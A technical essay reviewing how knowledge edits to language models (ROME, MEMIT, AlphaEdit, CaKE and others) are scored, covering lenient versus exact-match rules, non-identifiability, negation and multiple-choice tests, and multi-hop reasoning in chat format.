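Researchers usually judge whether an edit has worked by the share of test prompts on which the edited model's output satisfies some rule, and published scores are often close to 100%. But they use the same names for different rules, and the choice of rule can change a score by tens of percentage points. Even under the strictest rule, a perfect score on the edited prompts does not show how the model will answer other questions.

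### How researchers compute the scores

CounterFact and similar datasets list both the original answer and the new one. The usual efficacy rule for them counts an edit as successful if the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original. For $N$ edits with prompts $x_i$, and with $P'$ for the edited model's probabilities,

$$\text{efficacy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[P'(o_i^* \mid x_i) > P'(o_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

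where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. This rule is lenient because it compares only two answers. If the Darrieux edit left the model with 50% for "German", 4% for "English" and 3% for "French", the edit would count as a success, although the model would answer "German".

Exact match is stricter because the model must produce the new answer token for token. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues scored the same edits both ways. For AlphaEdit in Llama-3-8B, the choice made little difference on Multi-CounterFact, a version of CounterFact, with 99.4% by the lenient rule and 95.6% by exact match. On Wiki-CounterFact, the score was 92.4% by the lenient rule but 65.4% by exact match.

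Paraphrase scores are calculated by the same rules on reworded prompts, where the gap can be wider. Ye and colleagues measured 99.2% for ROME in Llama-3.1-8B using the lenient rule. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted matching tokens instead and got 42.2% for ROME on CounterFact paraphrases in Llama-3-8B, as reported in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. The models and prompts differed slightly, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

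When an answer has several tokens, the tester also has to decide what to feed the model after it predicts the first one. In free generation, the model continues from its own output, as it would in ordinary use. In teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training, the tester feeds in the correct preceding tokens regardless of what the model predicted. Suppose the right answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", with one token per word, and the model would have answered "Stanford University". The model gets the first token wrong, but the tester then supplies "Massachusetts", which makes "Institute", "of" and "Technology" easy to predict. The model scores 75% even though its own answer would have been wrong.

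*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers as *Built on Sand*, measured how much this matters. The researchers gave an unedited Llama-3-8B 2,000 questions from zsRE and used another model to check whether its answers agreed with the dataset. About a third did. The teacher-forced score was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest, so it barely distinguished questions the model answered correctly from questions it got wrong. Exact match was no better, giving only 0.5% on the correctly answered questions because the model worded its answers differently from the dataset.

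Specificity usually has a lenient rule too. Léon Blum was also a French speaker, so after the Darrieux edit the model passes the test on him if it still gives "French" a higher probability than "English". It would pass even if its answer had changed from "French" to "German". The 2026 paper tested how much such changes affect the score by varying the setting in MEMIT that controls how strongly an update favours old facts over new ones. Over a 10,000-fold range, the specificity score on Multi-CounterFact only moved between 87.1% and 89.7%. The researchers also compared the $k$ most likely next tokens before and after editing, $S_k$ and $S_k'$, by their overlap

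$$\frac{|S_k \cap S_k'|}{k}$$

With $k = 1$, this measures how often the most likely next token stayed the same. It ranged from 95.4% down to 74.1%. At MEMIT's standard setting it was 76.8%, so the most likely next token changed on nearly a quarter of the prompts that the edits should have left alone. The usual score, however, fell by less than two points.

A change in the predicted token doesn't always mean the model has lost the fact, because it may switch from "French" to "the" on its way to "the French language". The overlap measure therefore probably overstates the damage to facts, but the usual score clearly misses a lot.

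### Letting the model answer freely

Yang and colleagues asked how well edits work when the model answers questions as it would for a user. They built a dataset, QAEdit, from three collections of ordinary quiz and search questions, and edited in the correct answers to questions the model got wrong. Correcting wrong answers avoids a weakness of CounterFact, where almost every edit replaces a true answer with a false one.

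Earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96%, but six editing methods averaged 38.5% on QAEdit with Llama-2-7B. That average includes GRACE and WISE, which attach extra components to the model and scored 1.2% and 21.6%. The other four methods averaged about 52%, with ROME at 58.5% and MEMIT at 55.2%.

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause of the drop by changing one feature of the test at a time, using 3,000 of the questions and Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

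| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Free generation, cut off at the length of the right answer | 100% | 96.7% | 92.9% |
| Another model judges whether the answer is right | 100% | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| The edited model decides when to stop | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% |
| A task instruction comes before the question | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

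Dropping teacher forcing lowers scores by at most a few points here, though it lowers them by 8 to 14 points when the prompt includes an instruction. Scores fall by far the most when the model is allowed to continue past the length of the right answer. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model produced "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, continued the right answer, "April 1st", into "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

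The 38.5% figure is therefore a good measure of how usable the edited models are, but a poor measure of whether they have the new fact, since a model that repeats Röntgen's name has at least retrieved it. Still, models don't usually repeat themselves this way when they recall a pretrained fact, so the edit seems to have made a string of tokens very likely without making the model treat it as the answer to a question.

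The results were worse after many edits. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the average success rate was about 10%, and for ROME and MEMIT it was at most 0.2%. Even with teacher forcing, ROME scored only 3% to 11%. Newer methods work much better with large numbers of edits. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2026) reports that a form of fine-tuning limited to selected parts of the model sustained 100,000 edits without harming the model's general abilities.

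Single edits can also be less stable than they look. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes tests that vary the meaning or wording of a prompt in controlled ways and measure how uncertain the model's answers become. Editing consistently increased this uncertainty, both with least-squares methods such as ROME and MEMIT and with other methods that change weights.

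### Many models fit the same edit

Better scoring rules would not remove a more basic problem, which Ye and colleagues call non-identifiability. Their argument goes as follows.

1. A language model is a collection of conditional probabilities, one for every possible next token after every possible text.
2. An edit request specifies what should happen on a very small amount of text, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English". Let $p$ be a probability distribution that covers only this text. The edit fits perfectly when the model's distribution $P_\theta$ brings the following quantity to zero:

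$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, P_\theta] = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{P_\theta(x)}$$

3. A question that isn't in the edit request has $p(x) = 0$, so it adds nothing to the sum. The model can answer it in any way without making the fit worse.
4. Infinitely many models therefore fit the edit equally well and disagree about everything else.
5. Which of them the editor ends up with depends on other things, including the weights before the edit, the choice of layer and the details of the optimisation.

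Models that behave very differently could have the same score on an edited prompt. Suppose an edit is meant to make a model treat English as Danielle Darrieux's native language. One model might then answer "English" whenever a prompt mentions her, and another only when the prompt matches the edited one word for word. A third might answer questions about her language in line with the edit and also infer that she could follow a film in English without subtitles.

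A good fit to the edited prompts doesn't guarantee correct answers to other questions, but the model may still answer them correctly. The same is true of ordinary training, where models generalise even though no training text contains every question people ask. An edit, though, provides less text to narrow down the possible models. A pretrained fact has usually appeared in many contexts, each of which rules out some models that would otherwise fit. A typical edit provides one sentence, with random text in front of it and perhaps one extra prompt to keep the subject recognisable.

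Data from Ye and colleagues illustrate the problem. They made single edits from EVOKE, a dataset built largely from CounterFact, and tested the models on related questions. One edit changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. A question about the same subject asks for his profession, and a question about the same relation asks where someone else, Max Mosley, comes from. "Philadelphia" is the wrong answer to both. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns give the share of questions on which the new answer had a higher probability than the correct one.

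| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Same subject, other relation | Same relation, other subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 98.7% | 88.2% | 92.2% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 77.6% | 26.0% | 60.1% |
| ROME | 100% | 99.2% | 57.4% | 15.5% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 99.4% | 72.9% | 18.3% |

The first column is almost no help in predicting the last two. Fine-tuning made "Philadelphia" more likely almost everywhere, while ROME and MEMIT did so mainly where the prompt mentioned Hughes. MEMIT behaved similarly in two other models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. Across all three models, the share of questions about the same subject on which the new answer was more likely than the correct one rose from 2–6% before editing to 70–75% after. For questions about the same relation but another subject, it rose from 10–16% to 18–21%.

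This follows from how MEMIT and ROME work, since their keys represent the subject's name but not the relation. The counts use the lenient comparison, so a third word could be more likely than both "Philadelphia" and "musician", and the model wouldn't necessarily give Hughes's profession as "Philadelphia" in 73% of cases. Still, the new answer shouldn't gain so much on a question about someone's job.

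The learning rate is the clearest example of a side condition that affects the result. Most locate-then-edit methods search for the vector that produces the new answer using a learning rate of 0.5, inherited from ROME and MEMIT, and then shrink the vector if it becomes too long. This reaches the new answer quickly, so nobody had reason to object to it. But Ye and colleagues found that, even after shrinking, the vectors are much longer than the model's normal ones for a subject. When they lowered the rate to 0.01 and allowed 100 steps instead of 25, the vectors fell within the normal range. This version of MEMIT overfitted less in all their tests than MEMIT-LTI, which adds three constraints designed to prevent overfitting.

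Both learning rates meet the objective of the edit, so the efficacy score could not have shown that one was better. The same group found that edited models that did badly on these tests often used the new fact correctly in ordinary chat, so a high overfitting count doesn't show that a model can't use the fact.

### Adding the word "not"

If edits mostly link a subject to the new answer, as Liu and colleagues suspect, changing "is" to "is not" should barely change the model's answer. To test this, they used nine locate-then-edit methods to insert 2,000 facts from each of four datasets into Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They gave the models the plain prompt and a negated one, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned that her mother language is English should not continue the negated prompt with "English".

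The table below shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the new answer after editing with AlphaEdit. The last column shows how often the new answer was merely more likely than the original. For zsRE, which lists no original answers, that column instead shows how much of the model's output matched the new answer.

| Dataset | Plain prompt, exact match | Negated prompt, exact match | Negated prompt, lenient rule |
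|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 94.6% |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 92.8% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 78.2% |

On the first three datasets, the models often gave the new answer when it was the one answer they should have avoided. But on Wiki-CounterFact, the model edited with one method almost never gave the new answer after "not", and the other eight methods did about as well, with rates of 5% to 8%. *Built on Sand* nevertheless concludes that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets. It also says these unwanted answers are usually more frequent on Wiki-CounterFact, but its tables show the opposite.

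Under the lenient rule, the Wiki-CounterFact figure is 78.2%, which looks like another failure. The two figures are compatible if the model usually continued with a third phrase but gave the new answer a higher probability than the original. So whether AlphaEdit appears sensitive to the word "not" on this dataset depends on the scoring rule.

The researchers also reversed the edit by training the models to produce "English" after "is not". The models edited with AlphaEdit then gave the new answer on 83.0% of the plain Multi-CounterFact prompts. This follows fairly directly from the method, which is only designed to make the model produce "English". Nothing in the procedure represents the claim that her language is *not* English, so an editor can't use it to record a negative fact.

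Liu and colleagues did not run the negation test on unedited models, which is a serious gap. They needed to measure two rates. The first is how often an unedited model continues the negated prompt with "English". This rate may be well above zero, because "English" is a good continuation before the edit, as in "is not English but French". The second is how often an unedited model continues the prompt with "French", which would be the corresponding mistake for a pretrained fact. If it did so about 73% of the time, the edited fact would be no worse than the original one.

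Unedited models might well make many such mistakes. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models without any edits handle negated statements badly, often misclassifying them as hallucinations. The paper also reports that using AlphaEdit to install 1,000 negated facts improved results only slightly. Part of what looks like a defect in the edits may therefore be a general weakness of the models. However, a general weakness wouldn't easily explain why the same model did so well on Wiki-CounterFact.

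Liu and colleagues ran a second test with better controls, in which they asked each edited model to act as a strict fact-checker and judge whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true. They excluded statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, and those for which it gave no true-or-false answer before the edit. With AlphaEdit, Llama called 76.5% of the remaining Multi-CounterFact statements true, compared with an efficacy of 95.6%. On MQuAKE, it called only 33.5% true. Qwen called 31.2% true on Multi-CounterFact, compared with an efficacy of 86.0%.

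These gaps are harder to dismiss than the negation results, because the prompt contains the new answer and the model only has to label it true. But a model that answered "true" to everything would get a perfect score, since the test contains no statements that should be false after the edit. A tendency to answer "true" may explain why Qwen, after editing with a method called EMMET, gave the new answer on only 38.2% of MQuAKE prompts but called 74.1% of the statements true. The test also has no comparison with pretrained facts, such as how often the unedited model answered "true" to the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue was French.

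### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested whether edited models choose the new answer over the original. In their example, a model places Superman in the "New Gods" universe, and an edit changes this to "DC Universe". The edited model generates the new answer when asked directly. They then give it a multiple-choice question with both answers and sometimes a third option to say it is uncertain. They use the term "surface compliance" for cases where the model generates the new answer but doesn't choose it.

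They made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B with each of three methods. AlphaEdit was one, and the others were RLEdit, a learned editor trained by reinforcement learning, and UltraEdit, which needs no training. They also measured how far each edit had shifted the model's probabilities. Their likelihood margin compares the new answer $y_e$ with the answer $f_\theta(x_e)$ that the model gave before the edit:

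$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = \log P'(y_e \mid x_e) - \log P'(f_\theta(x_e) \mid x_e)$$

The margin is positive exactly when an edit succeeds under the lenient rule, but it also measures how much more likely the new answer is than the old one. With natural logarithms, a margin of 3 means the new answer is about 20 times as likely as the old one.

RLEdit's average margin was 8.17, or a factor of about 3,500. Its edited models generated the new answer 72.5% of the time but chose it in only 41.9% of multiple-choice questions. The unedited model chose it in 33.7%, so editing raised the rate by only about 8 percentage points. UltraEdit had a smaller margin of 2.95, and its models generated the new answer 58.5% of the time but chose it only 37.3% of the time. But AlphaEdit, with a margin of 14.40, scored 78.0% when generating and 79.4% when choosing.

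Gu and colleagues describe surface compliance as pervasive, and it is for RLEdit and UltraEdit, but AlphaEdit largely passes their test. AlphaEdit also did the most damage to unrelated answers, whose log-probabilities moved by 6.32 on average, compared with 4.71 for RLEdit and 2.46 for UltraEdit.

The researchers then added short passages to the prompt, some supporting the original answer and others the new one. When the passage supported the original answer, the rate of choosing the new one fell from 41.9% to 15.9% for RLEdit and from 37.3% to 14.5% for UltraEdit. The drop was larger in all three edited models than in the unedited model, where the rate fell from 33.7% to 14.0%. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that edited memories are fragile. Other researchers have found prefixes that bring back the old answer.

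However, the unedited model's own answers changed just as easily. When given a passage supporting the new answer, it chose that answer in 88.5% of cases. A pretrained fact that a few sentences of contrary text can override isn't a very demanding standard, and edited facts can hardly be expected to hold up better. The passages supporting the original answer also had an advantage, because the unedited model had written them and the researchers kept only those that led it back to that answer.

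Another type of passage supported a third answer not among the options. For the question of who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, the options were "Aubert" (the model's original answer) and "John Russell Hind" (the new one), but the passage credited Karl Ludwig Harding. AlphaEdit's rate fell from 79.4% to 53.6%, and models often chose the uncertain option when they could. Gu and colleagues call this "cognitive deadlock", but a person who had just read that neither option was right might reasonably say they were uncertain too.

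Finally, Gu and colleagues edited the same 1,000 facts three times, first to the correct answer, then to a false one, and then back to the correct one. Models edited with AlphaEdit chose the answer from the latest edit in 79.4% of cases after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. With RLEdit, the figures were 41.9%, 8.4% and 27.8%. Gu and colleagues conclude that conflicting edits leave lasting traces that make a fact harder to change again. They may be right, but each model had received 3,000 edits by the third round, and large numbers of edits do damage even when they don't conflict. Separating the two causes would require comparing the second round with one that edited 1,000 unrelated facts.

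### Missing knowledge or an unfamiliar format?

A model that generates "DC Universe" but chooses "New Gods" may lack the new fact in some important sense, or it may have trouble with multiple-choice questions. Some results for the unedited model suggest that the format matters a lot. Adding the uncertain option raised the share of new answers it chose from about 40% to about 50%, although an extra option should take choices away from the other two. Passages on unrelated subjects, such as a country house in Scotland, cut the share from 33.7% to 17.6%. Gu and colleagues checked that the order of the options made little difference, but only in the unedited model, and an edit could have made a model more likely to choose the first option.

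The format can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaEdit's models answered the same questions without difficulty. RLEdit and UltraEdit also don't seem to have destroyed their models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Gu and colleagues single out AlphaEdit as the method whose scores on general benchmarks declined notably as edits accumulated, and one of those benchmarks, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam.

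Where the edits were made may be part of the reason. AlphaEdit changed layers 4 to 8 of the model's 32, while RLEdit and UltraEdit changed layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. Edits to the earlier lookup layers also carried over better to multiple-choice questions in experiments by Guo and colleagues. But the three methods differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether location matters.

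A more direct test would give the edited models multiple-choice questions about comparable unedited facts. If RLEdit's models could generate the correct answers but often failed to choose them, the cause would be the question format or general damage to the model. If they chose those answers reliably and failed only on the edited facts, it would be much harder to argue that they had learned the new facts the same way as the old ones.

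## Do edited models use the new fact when they reason?

Someone who learned that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English could also give the mother tongue of the star of *The Earrings of Madame de…*, if they remembered that Darrieux was the star. An edited model may be unable to do this, even if it generates "English" when asked directly about Darrieux or picks it from a list.

Researchers usually test this with multi-hop questions, which require the edited fact and at least one other. A chain of facts normally leads to one definite answer, so these questions leave less doubt about what should follow from an edit. Edited models did badly on them in 2023 and for several years afterwards. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues got much better results from the same editing methods by letting the models reply as chatbots.

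### The first tests

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, several thousand edits with questions about their consequences. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, the model should then name Carminowe as a sibling of the label's founder. Other questions check whether the edit carries over to the name "Prince Roger Nelson", or whether the model still names Prince's mother correctly.

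The researchers counted only edits that worked on a direct question, and only follow-up questions for which the model already knew the other facts. Even so, average scores for ROME, MEMIT and MEND ranged from 38% to 66%. These averages include the easy questions that use another name for the subject, where every score was at least 86.8%. On the two-step questions, ROME averaged about 38% in GPT-2 and MEND about 15%.

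In samples of 200 failures from each of three ROME-edited models, only 20% to 27% of the answers repeated the original one. In the rest, the model avoided the question, for example by calling the answer "a mystery", or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. The edits had disturbed the related facts without updating them correctly.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models on questions that require chaining two to four facts. For example, one edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, and the model then has to say who is married to the British prime minister. The answer should change from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty. Each question is worded three ways, and the model passes if it answers any of them correctly. The table shows results for GPT-J on the main dataset, where the new facts are false. The unedited model is scored against the original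 answers.

| Method | Recalls every fact in the chain separately | Multi-hop question, answered directly | Multi-hop question, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The unedited model could recall every fact in these chains but combined them correctly only 40.5% of the time. The ROME-edited model recalled all the facts in 84.6% of chains. If it could use edited facts equally well, it should have answered about 34% of the questions correctly (0.846 × 40.5%), but it answered only 7.4%. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) adds that edited models generally do worse as the number of steps grows.

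Writing out the steps narrowed the gap for ROME. It also raised MEND's score from 16.0% to 38.2% on a second dataset of real changes, mostly in who holds an office. Zhong and colleagues concluded that edited models benefit greatly from stating facts explicitly and struggle to use them internally.

Both studies also found that models could reason quite well from a new fact when it was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" in front of the question, without changing the weights. This beat ROME by 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Zhong and colleagues built a system called MeLLo that stores edits as sentences, splits a question into steps and looks up the relevant sentence for each step. With one chain edited at a time, GPT-J scored 38.9% using MeLLo, almost the same as the unedited model scored on its pretrained facts.

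### Asking for the fact in reverse

Some consequences of an edit follow from the new fact alone. If Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling. ROME's formula gives little reason to expect an edited model to make this step. ROME stores the new value under a key for "Prince", but a prompt about "Nicholas Carminowe" produces a different key, and the edit may barely change the value for that key. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 investigation by Thibodeau that found ROME edits often fail in reverse.

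RippleEdits groups reversals with other logical consequences, such as siblings having the same mother, so it is hard to tell how often edited models handle reversals correctly. On this group, GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8% for randomly chosen facts but only 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because the model has more related facts to update.

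*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested reversed questions separately from direct ones, using AlphaEdit on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. One direct question asks when scientists discovered the DNA double helix, and its reverse asks which molecule's structure they determined in 1953. As the number of training examples grew, answers to direct questions stopped improving or got worse, while answers to reversed questions stayed stable. The researchers take this as a sign that the edited models hold contradictory knowledge.

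But every question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and most of the average scores are between about 20% and 35%. Individual models' scores differ by multiples of 4.17 percentage points, which suggests that each score comes from only 24 questions. On 24 questions, a model that guessed could easily score anywhere from 8% to 42%. The study's other main finding about editing is that edits spread too far, but Luo and colleagues estimate the spread as 1 minus the accuracy on multi-hop questions. An edit that didn't spread at all could therefore count as spreading too far, because the model would get those questions wrong.

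Language models can also fail to reverse facts learned in ordinary training, a problem called the reversal curse, so even a clear failure to reverse an edited fact would not show that the edit was superficial. A fair test would compare edited facts with pretrained facts that the training text states in only one direction.

### Two lookups in one pass

A model that has to answer a two-step question at once must look up both facts in a single pass through its layers, and in the right order. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, describe how this works for prompts such as "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is":

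1. At the end of the phrase about the Eiffel Tower, early layers work out that the country is France.
2. Middle layers carry "France" and the request for a currency to the final position.
3. Later layers look up the currency of France there.

The researchers traced these steps in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. On questions the model answered correctly, the intermediate answer (here France) first became readable around layer 6 at the end of the phrase describing it, and around layer 13 at the final position. The final answer followed around layer 19. Activation patching supports this order. Replacing "France" with "China" at the final position should change the answer to the renminbi. Such swaps worked 85% of the time in Llama and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B. Swapping the relation, for example from currency to capital, worked only about 56% of the time.

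The account is incomplete, because even on correctly answered questions the intermediate answer was readable at the final position in only 68% of cases in Llama and 53% in Qwen. The models may sometimes use shortcuts, like the one from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The account still helps explain why unedited models also fail. On the hardest questions for Llama, the intermediate answer was readable at the final position only 18% of the time, and on average not until layer 21. Biran and colleagues described this problem in 2024 as "hopping too late".

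The same account predicts when an edit will fail. Suppose ROME edits an early layer so that the Burj Khalifa is in Spain, and someone asks which country has the world's tallest building. The question doesn't name the Burj Khalifa, so the model has to identify it first, and by then the vectors have already passed the edited layer. Later layers look up the location using weights that the edit did not change. If the edit instead makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, it should work, because the model needs the changed fact first and later layers only have to look up where the Eiffel Tower is.

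He and colleagues tested this by editing GPT-J with ROME at different depths in its 28 layers. They asked two-step questions from MQuAKE, with a prompt that encouraged the model to answer directly. In the table, "Alone" means a reworded question about only the edited fact.

| Edited layers | Edited fact first: alone | Edited fact first: two-step | Edited fact second: alone | Edited fact second: two-step |
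|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

In two-step reasoning, edits to early layers work better when the edited fact is used in the first step, and edits to late layers work better when it is used in the second. The raw scores understate this difference because late edits carry over badly to any new wording. For facts used in the second step, two-step accuracy was about 5% of the accuracy on the fact alone after an edit at layer 5, and 36% after an edit at layer 20. This is good evidence that the depth of an edit limits how the model can use the new fact.

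He and colleagues then wrote the same fact into six layers, which raised the average two-step score from 16.1% to 31.6%. Overuse of the new answer probably explains part of this gain. When the edited fact comes second, the new answer is also the right answer to the two-step question ("Spain" in the Burj Khalifa example), so a model that outputs "Spain" too readily will do well. On CounterFact, the share of neighbouring prompts for which the model still gave a higher probability to the original answer than to the new one fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. When the edited fact comes first, the right answer is a different word, and writing the fact into six layers scored slightly lower than writing it into one.

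Single edits can also make the new answer too strong. A model edited to believe that the Eiffel Tower is the tallest building may just say "Eiffel Tower" when asked which country the tallest building is in. When the researchers ruled out such intermediate answers and recounted the scores, the number of correct answers with edits at layer 5 rose from 85 to 121, close to the unedited model's 125. In these cases the edited model could often combine the facts, but it ranked the new answer above the right one.

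### Training the model to use the fact

Yao and colleagues designed CaKE to make a new fact available at both stages of a two-step question. It fine-tunes small additional matrices in every layer (LoRA) rather than writing a value into chosen layers. The training text includes several phrasings of the new fact and puzzles that require it. For an edit that makes someone a citizen of Japan, one puzzle describes three people wearing red, blue and green, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. The model has to identify the person before it can recall the fact, so it needs the fact in later layers. In another puzzle, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must give the page that shows the person's country of citizenship. Here the model has to recall Japan first and then use it to find the page.

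The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, so the puzzles don't reveal answers to the test questions. On the main MQuAKE dataset, CaKE reached 57.3% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 17.6% for ROME, 11.5% for MEMIT and 10.1% for AlphaEdit. IFMET, which edits both early and late layers but doesn't use such puzzles, reached 23.2%. CaKE changed scores on four general benchmarks by less than one percentage point.

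Some of this improvement may come from practice at two-step questions in general. The unedited model scored only 27.0%, presumably on the original answers, so after CaKE the model used its edited facts much better than it had used its pretrained ones. To measure the effect of practice, researchers could train a model on puzzles about one set of facts and test it on two-step questions about another. LoRA training on the plain facts also worked better with a larger model, scoring 27.6% with the small Llama model and 53.2% with the 70-billion-parameter version. CaKE reached 65.4% with the larger model.

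### Letting the model reply as a chatbot

Ye and colleagues argue that tests of immediate answers poorly reflect how people use current models. Such a test might present an unfinished sentence about the job of Thomas Davis Lamb's father and score only the tokens that come next, whereas a chatbot can write a few sentences before it answers.

They therefore gave edited models multi-hop questions in the ordinary chat format, without asking them to reason step by step. For example, after changing Spike Hughes's origin from London to Philadelphia, they asked "What famous food is associated with the city where Spike Hughes originates from?", to which the expected answer is cheesesteaks. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, marked each reply from 0 to 5 for how well it reasoned from the new fact, and gave 0 to replies based on the original one. Its marks agreed well with those of human raters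 on a sample of 100 replies (correlation 0.88). The table shows the average marks, rescaled to 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 9.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

ROME and MEMIT do far better here than the earlier results suggest. With ROME on Qwen, 56.7% of replies got full marks and 24.2% got zero, so the model usually either used the new fact through to the end of its reasoning or didn't use it at all.

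Ye and colleagues explain this by treating each relation as a function from subjects to objects. If $\varphi_1$ gives a person's city of origin and $\varphi_2$ gives a city's famous food, the reply to a question $q$ is

$$f = C(\varphi_1, \varphi_2;\, q)$$

where $C$ is the model's general ability to combine what it knows. The edit only has to change $\varphi_1(\text{Spike Hughes})$ from London to Philadelphia. The model already has $\varphi_2$ and $C$ from training. This is a way around the non-identifiability problem, because the edit doesn't have to determine the answer to every combined question by itself.

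If the score depends mostly on $C$, more capable models should score higher, and the researchers report that they do. But size has a surprisingly small effect. Qwen1.5-0.5B scored 47.4 with MEMIT, less than five points below a Llama model 16 times its size. Combining the facts may not be very hard once a model can write them down.

The scores for unedited models show only that the edits caused the improvement. These models were bound to score near zero, since the link between Hughes and Philadelphia came from the edit. The study doesn't report how they score on the original question, about a food associated with London, so we can't tell whether 65.8 is close to the score for a pretrained fact or far below it.

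### Is the model using its memory or its own text?

Qwen reasoned step by step in 81.3% of the correct replies after ROME edits. There are two ways to interpret this.

The edits may have given the models usable knowledge that older tests missed. Before editing, Qwen also reasoned step by step in 75% of its correct replies, so this is how it normally uses what it knows. Models also do badly with pretrained facts when they must answer immediately. Without edits, GPT-J scored 40.5% and Llama-3-8B scored 27.0%. If an edited fact only has to work as well as a pretrained one, it seems unfair to require the model to use it without writing out its reasoning.

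Alternatively, the edit may only have made the model write "Philadelphia". Once the reply contains "Spike Hughes comes from Philadelphia", the rest of the question is about Philadelphia, and the model can answer it by reading its own text. In one of the published replies, a MEMIT-edited Qwen first states that the original language of *Mariana Pineda* is Tamil (the edit had changed it from Spanish), then lists places where Tamil is an official language. An unedited model could have written the same list if someone had told it that the original language was Tamil. On this interpretation, the chat scores add little to what paraphrase scores already measure, and a superficial edit could score just as well.

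The earlier results fit this second explanation. GPT-J could reason from new facts that MeLLo supplied as text, and ROME's score on MQuAKE more than doubled when the model wrote out its steps. In another reply, Qwen gives the new fact, then retracts it and answers from the original one, which suggests that stating the new fact doesn't always lead the model to reason from it.

But the model's own text can't explain every success. In some of the remaining 18.7% of correct replies, the model gave the final answer straight away or explained the intermediate step only afterwards. It must have reached those answers without reading the new fact in its own reply. If "correct" means full marks, these replies account for at most about 11% of all the questions, which is consistent with the low scores on immediate answers.

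The distinction may not matter to a chatbot user if the model writes the fact down. It matters more when nothing in the question prompts the model to do so. If asked whether Darrieux would have needed an interpreter on a London film set, an edited model might answer as if she were a French speaker, without mentioning her mother tongue. *Believe It or Not* addresses this kind of indirect use with its estimation tasks.

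*PokeMQA* (2023) proposed counting a multi-hop answer only if every intermediate answer the model states is also correct. This excludes lucky guesses, but a model that reasons from its own text would still pass. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to control what the model writes, which Ye and colleagues did not do.

One experiment would keep the chat format but tell the model to reply with only the final answer. Replies containing anything more would be discarded. The experiment would also include pretrained facts that the model recalls on their own as reliably as the edited ones. Suppose that without written steps, the score for pretrained facts fell from 80 to 40. If the score for edited facts fell from 65 to about 32, the model would depend on written steps equally for both kinds of fact, and the edited facts would look like ordinary knowledge. If it fell to 5, most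 of the original 65 would have come from the model reading its own text. The experiment should also score questions separately by whether the edited fact comes first or second, since ROME does much better when it comes first, as in the Spike Hughes question.

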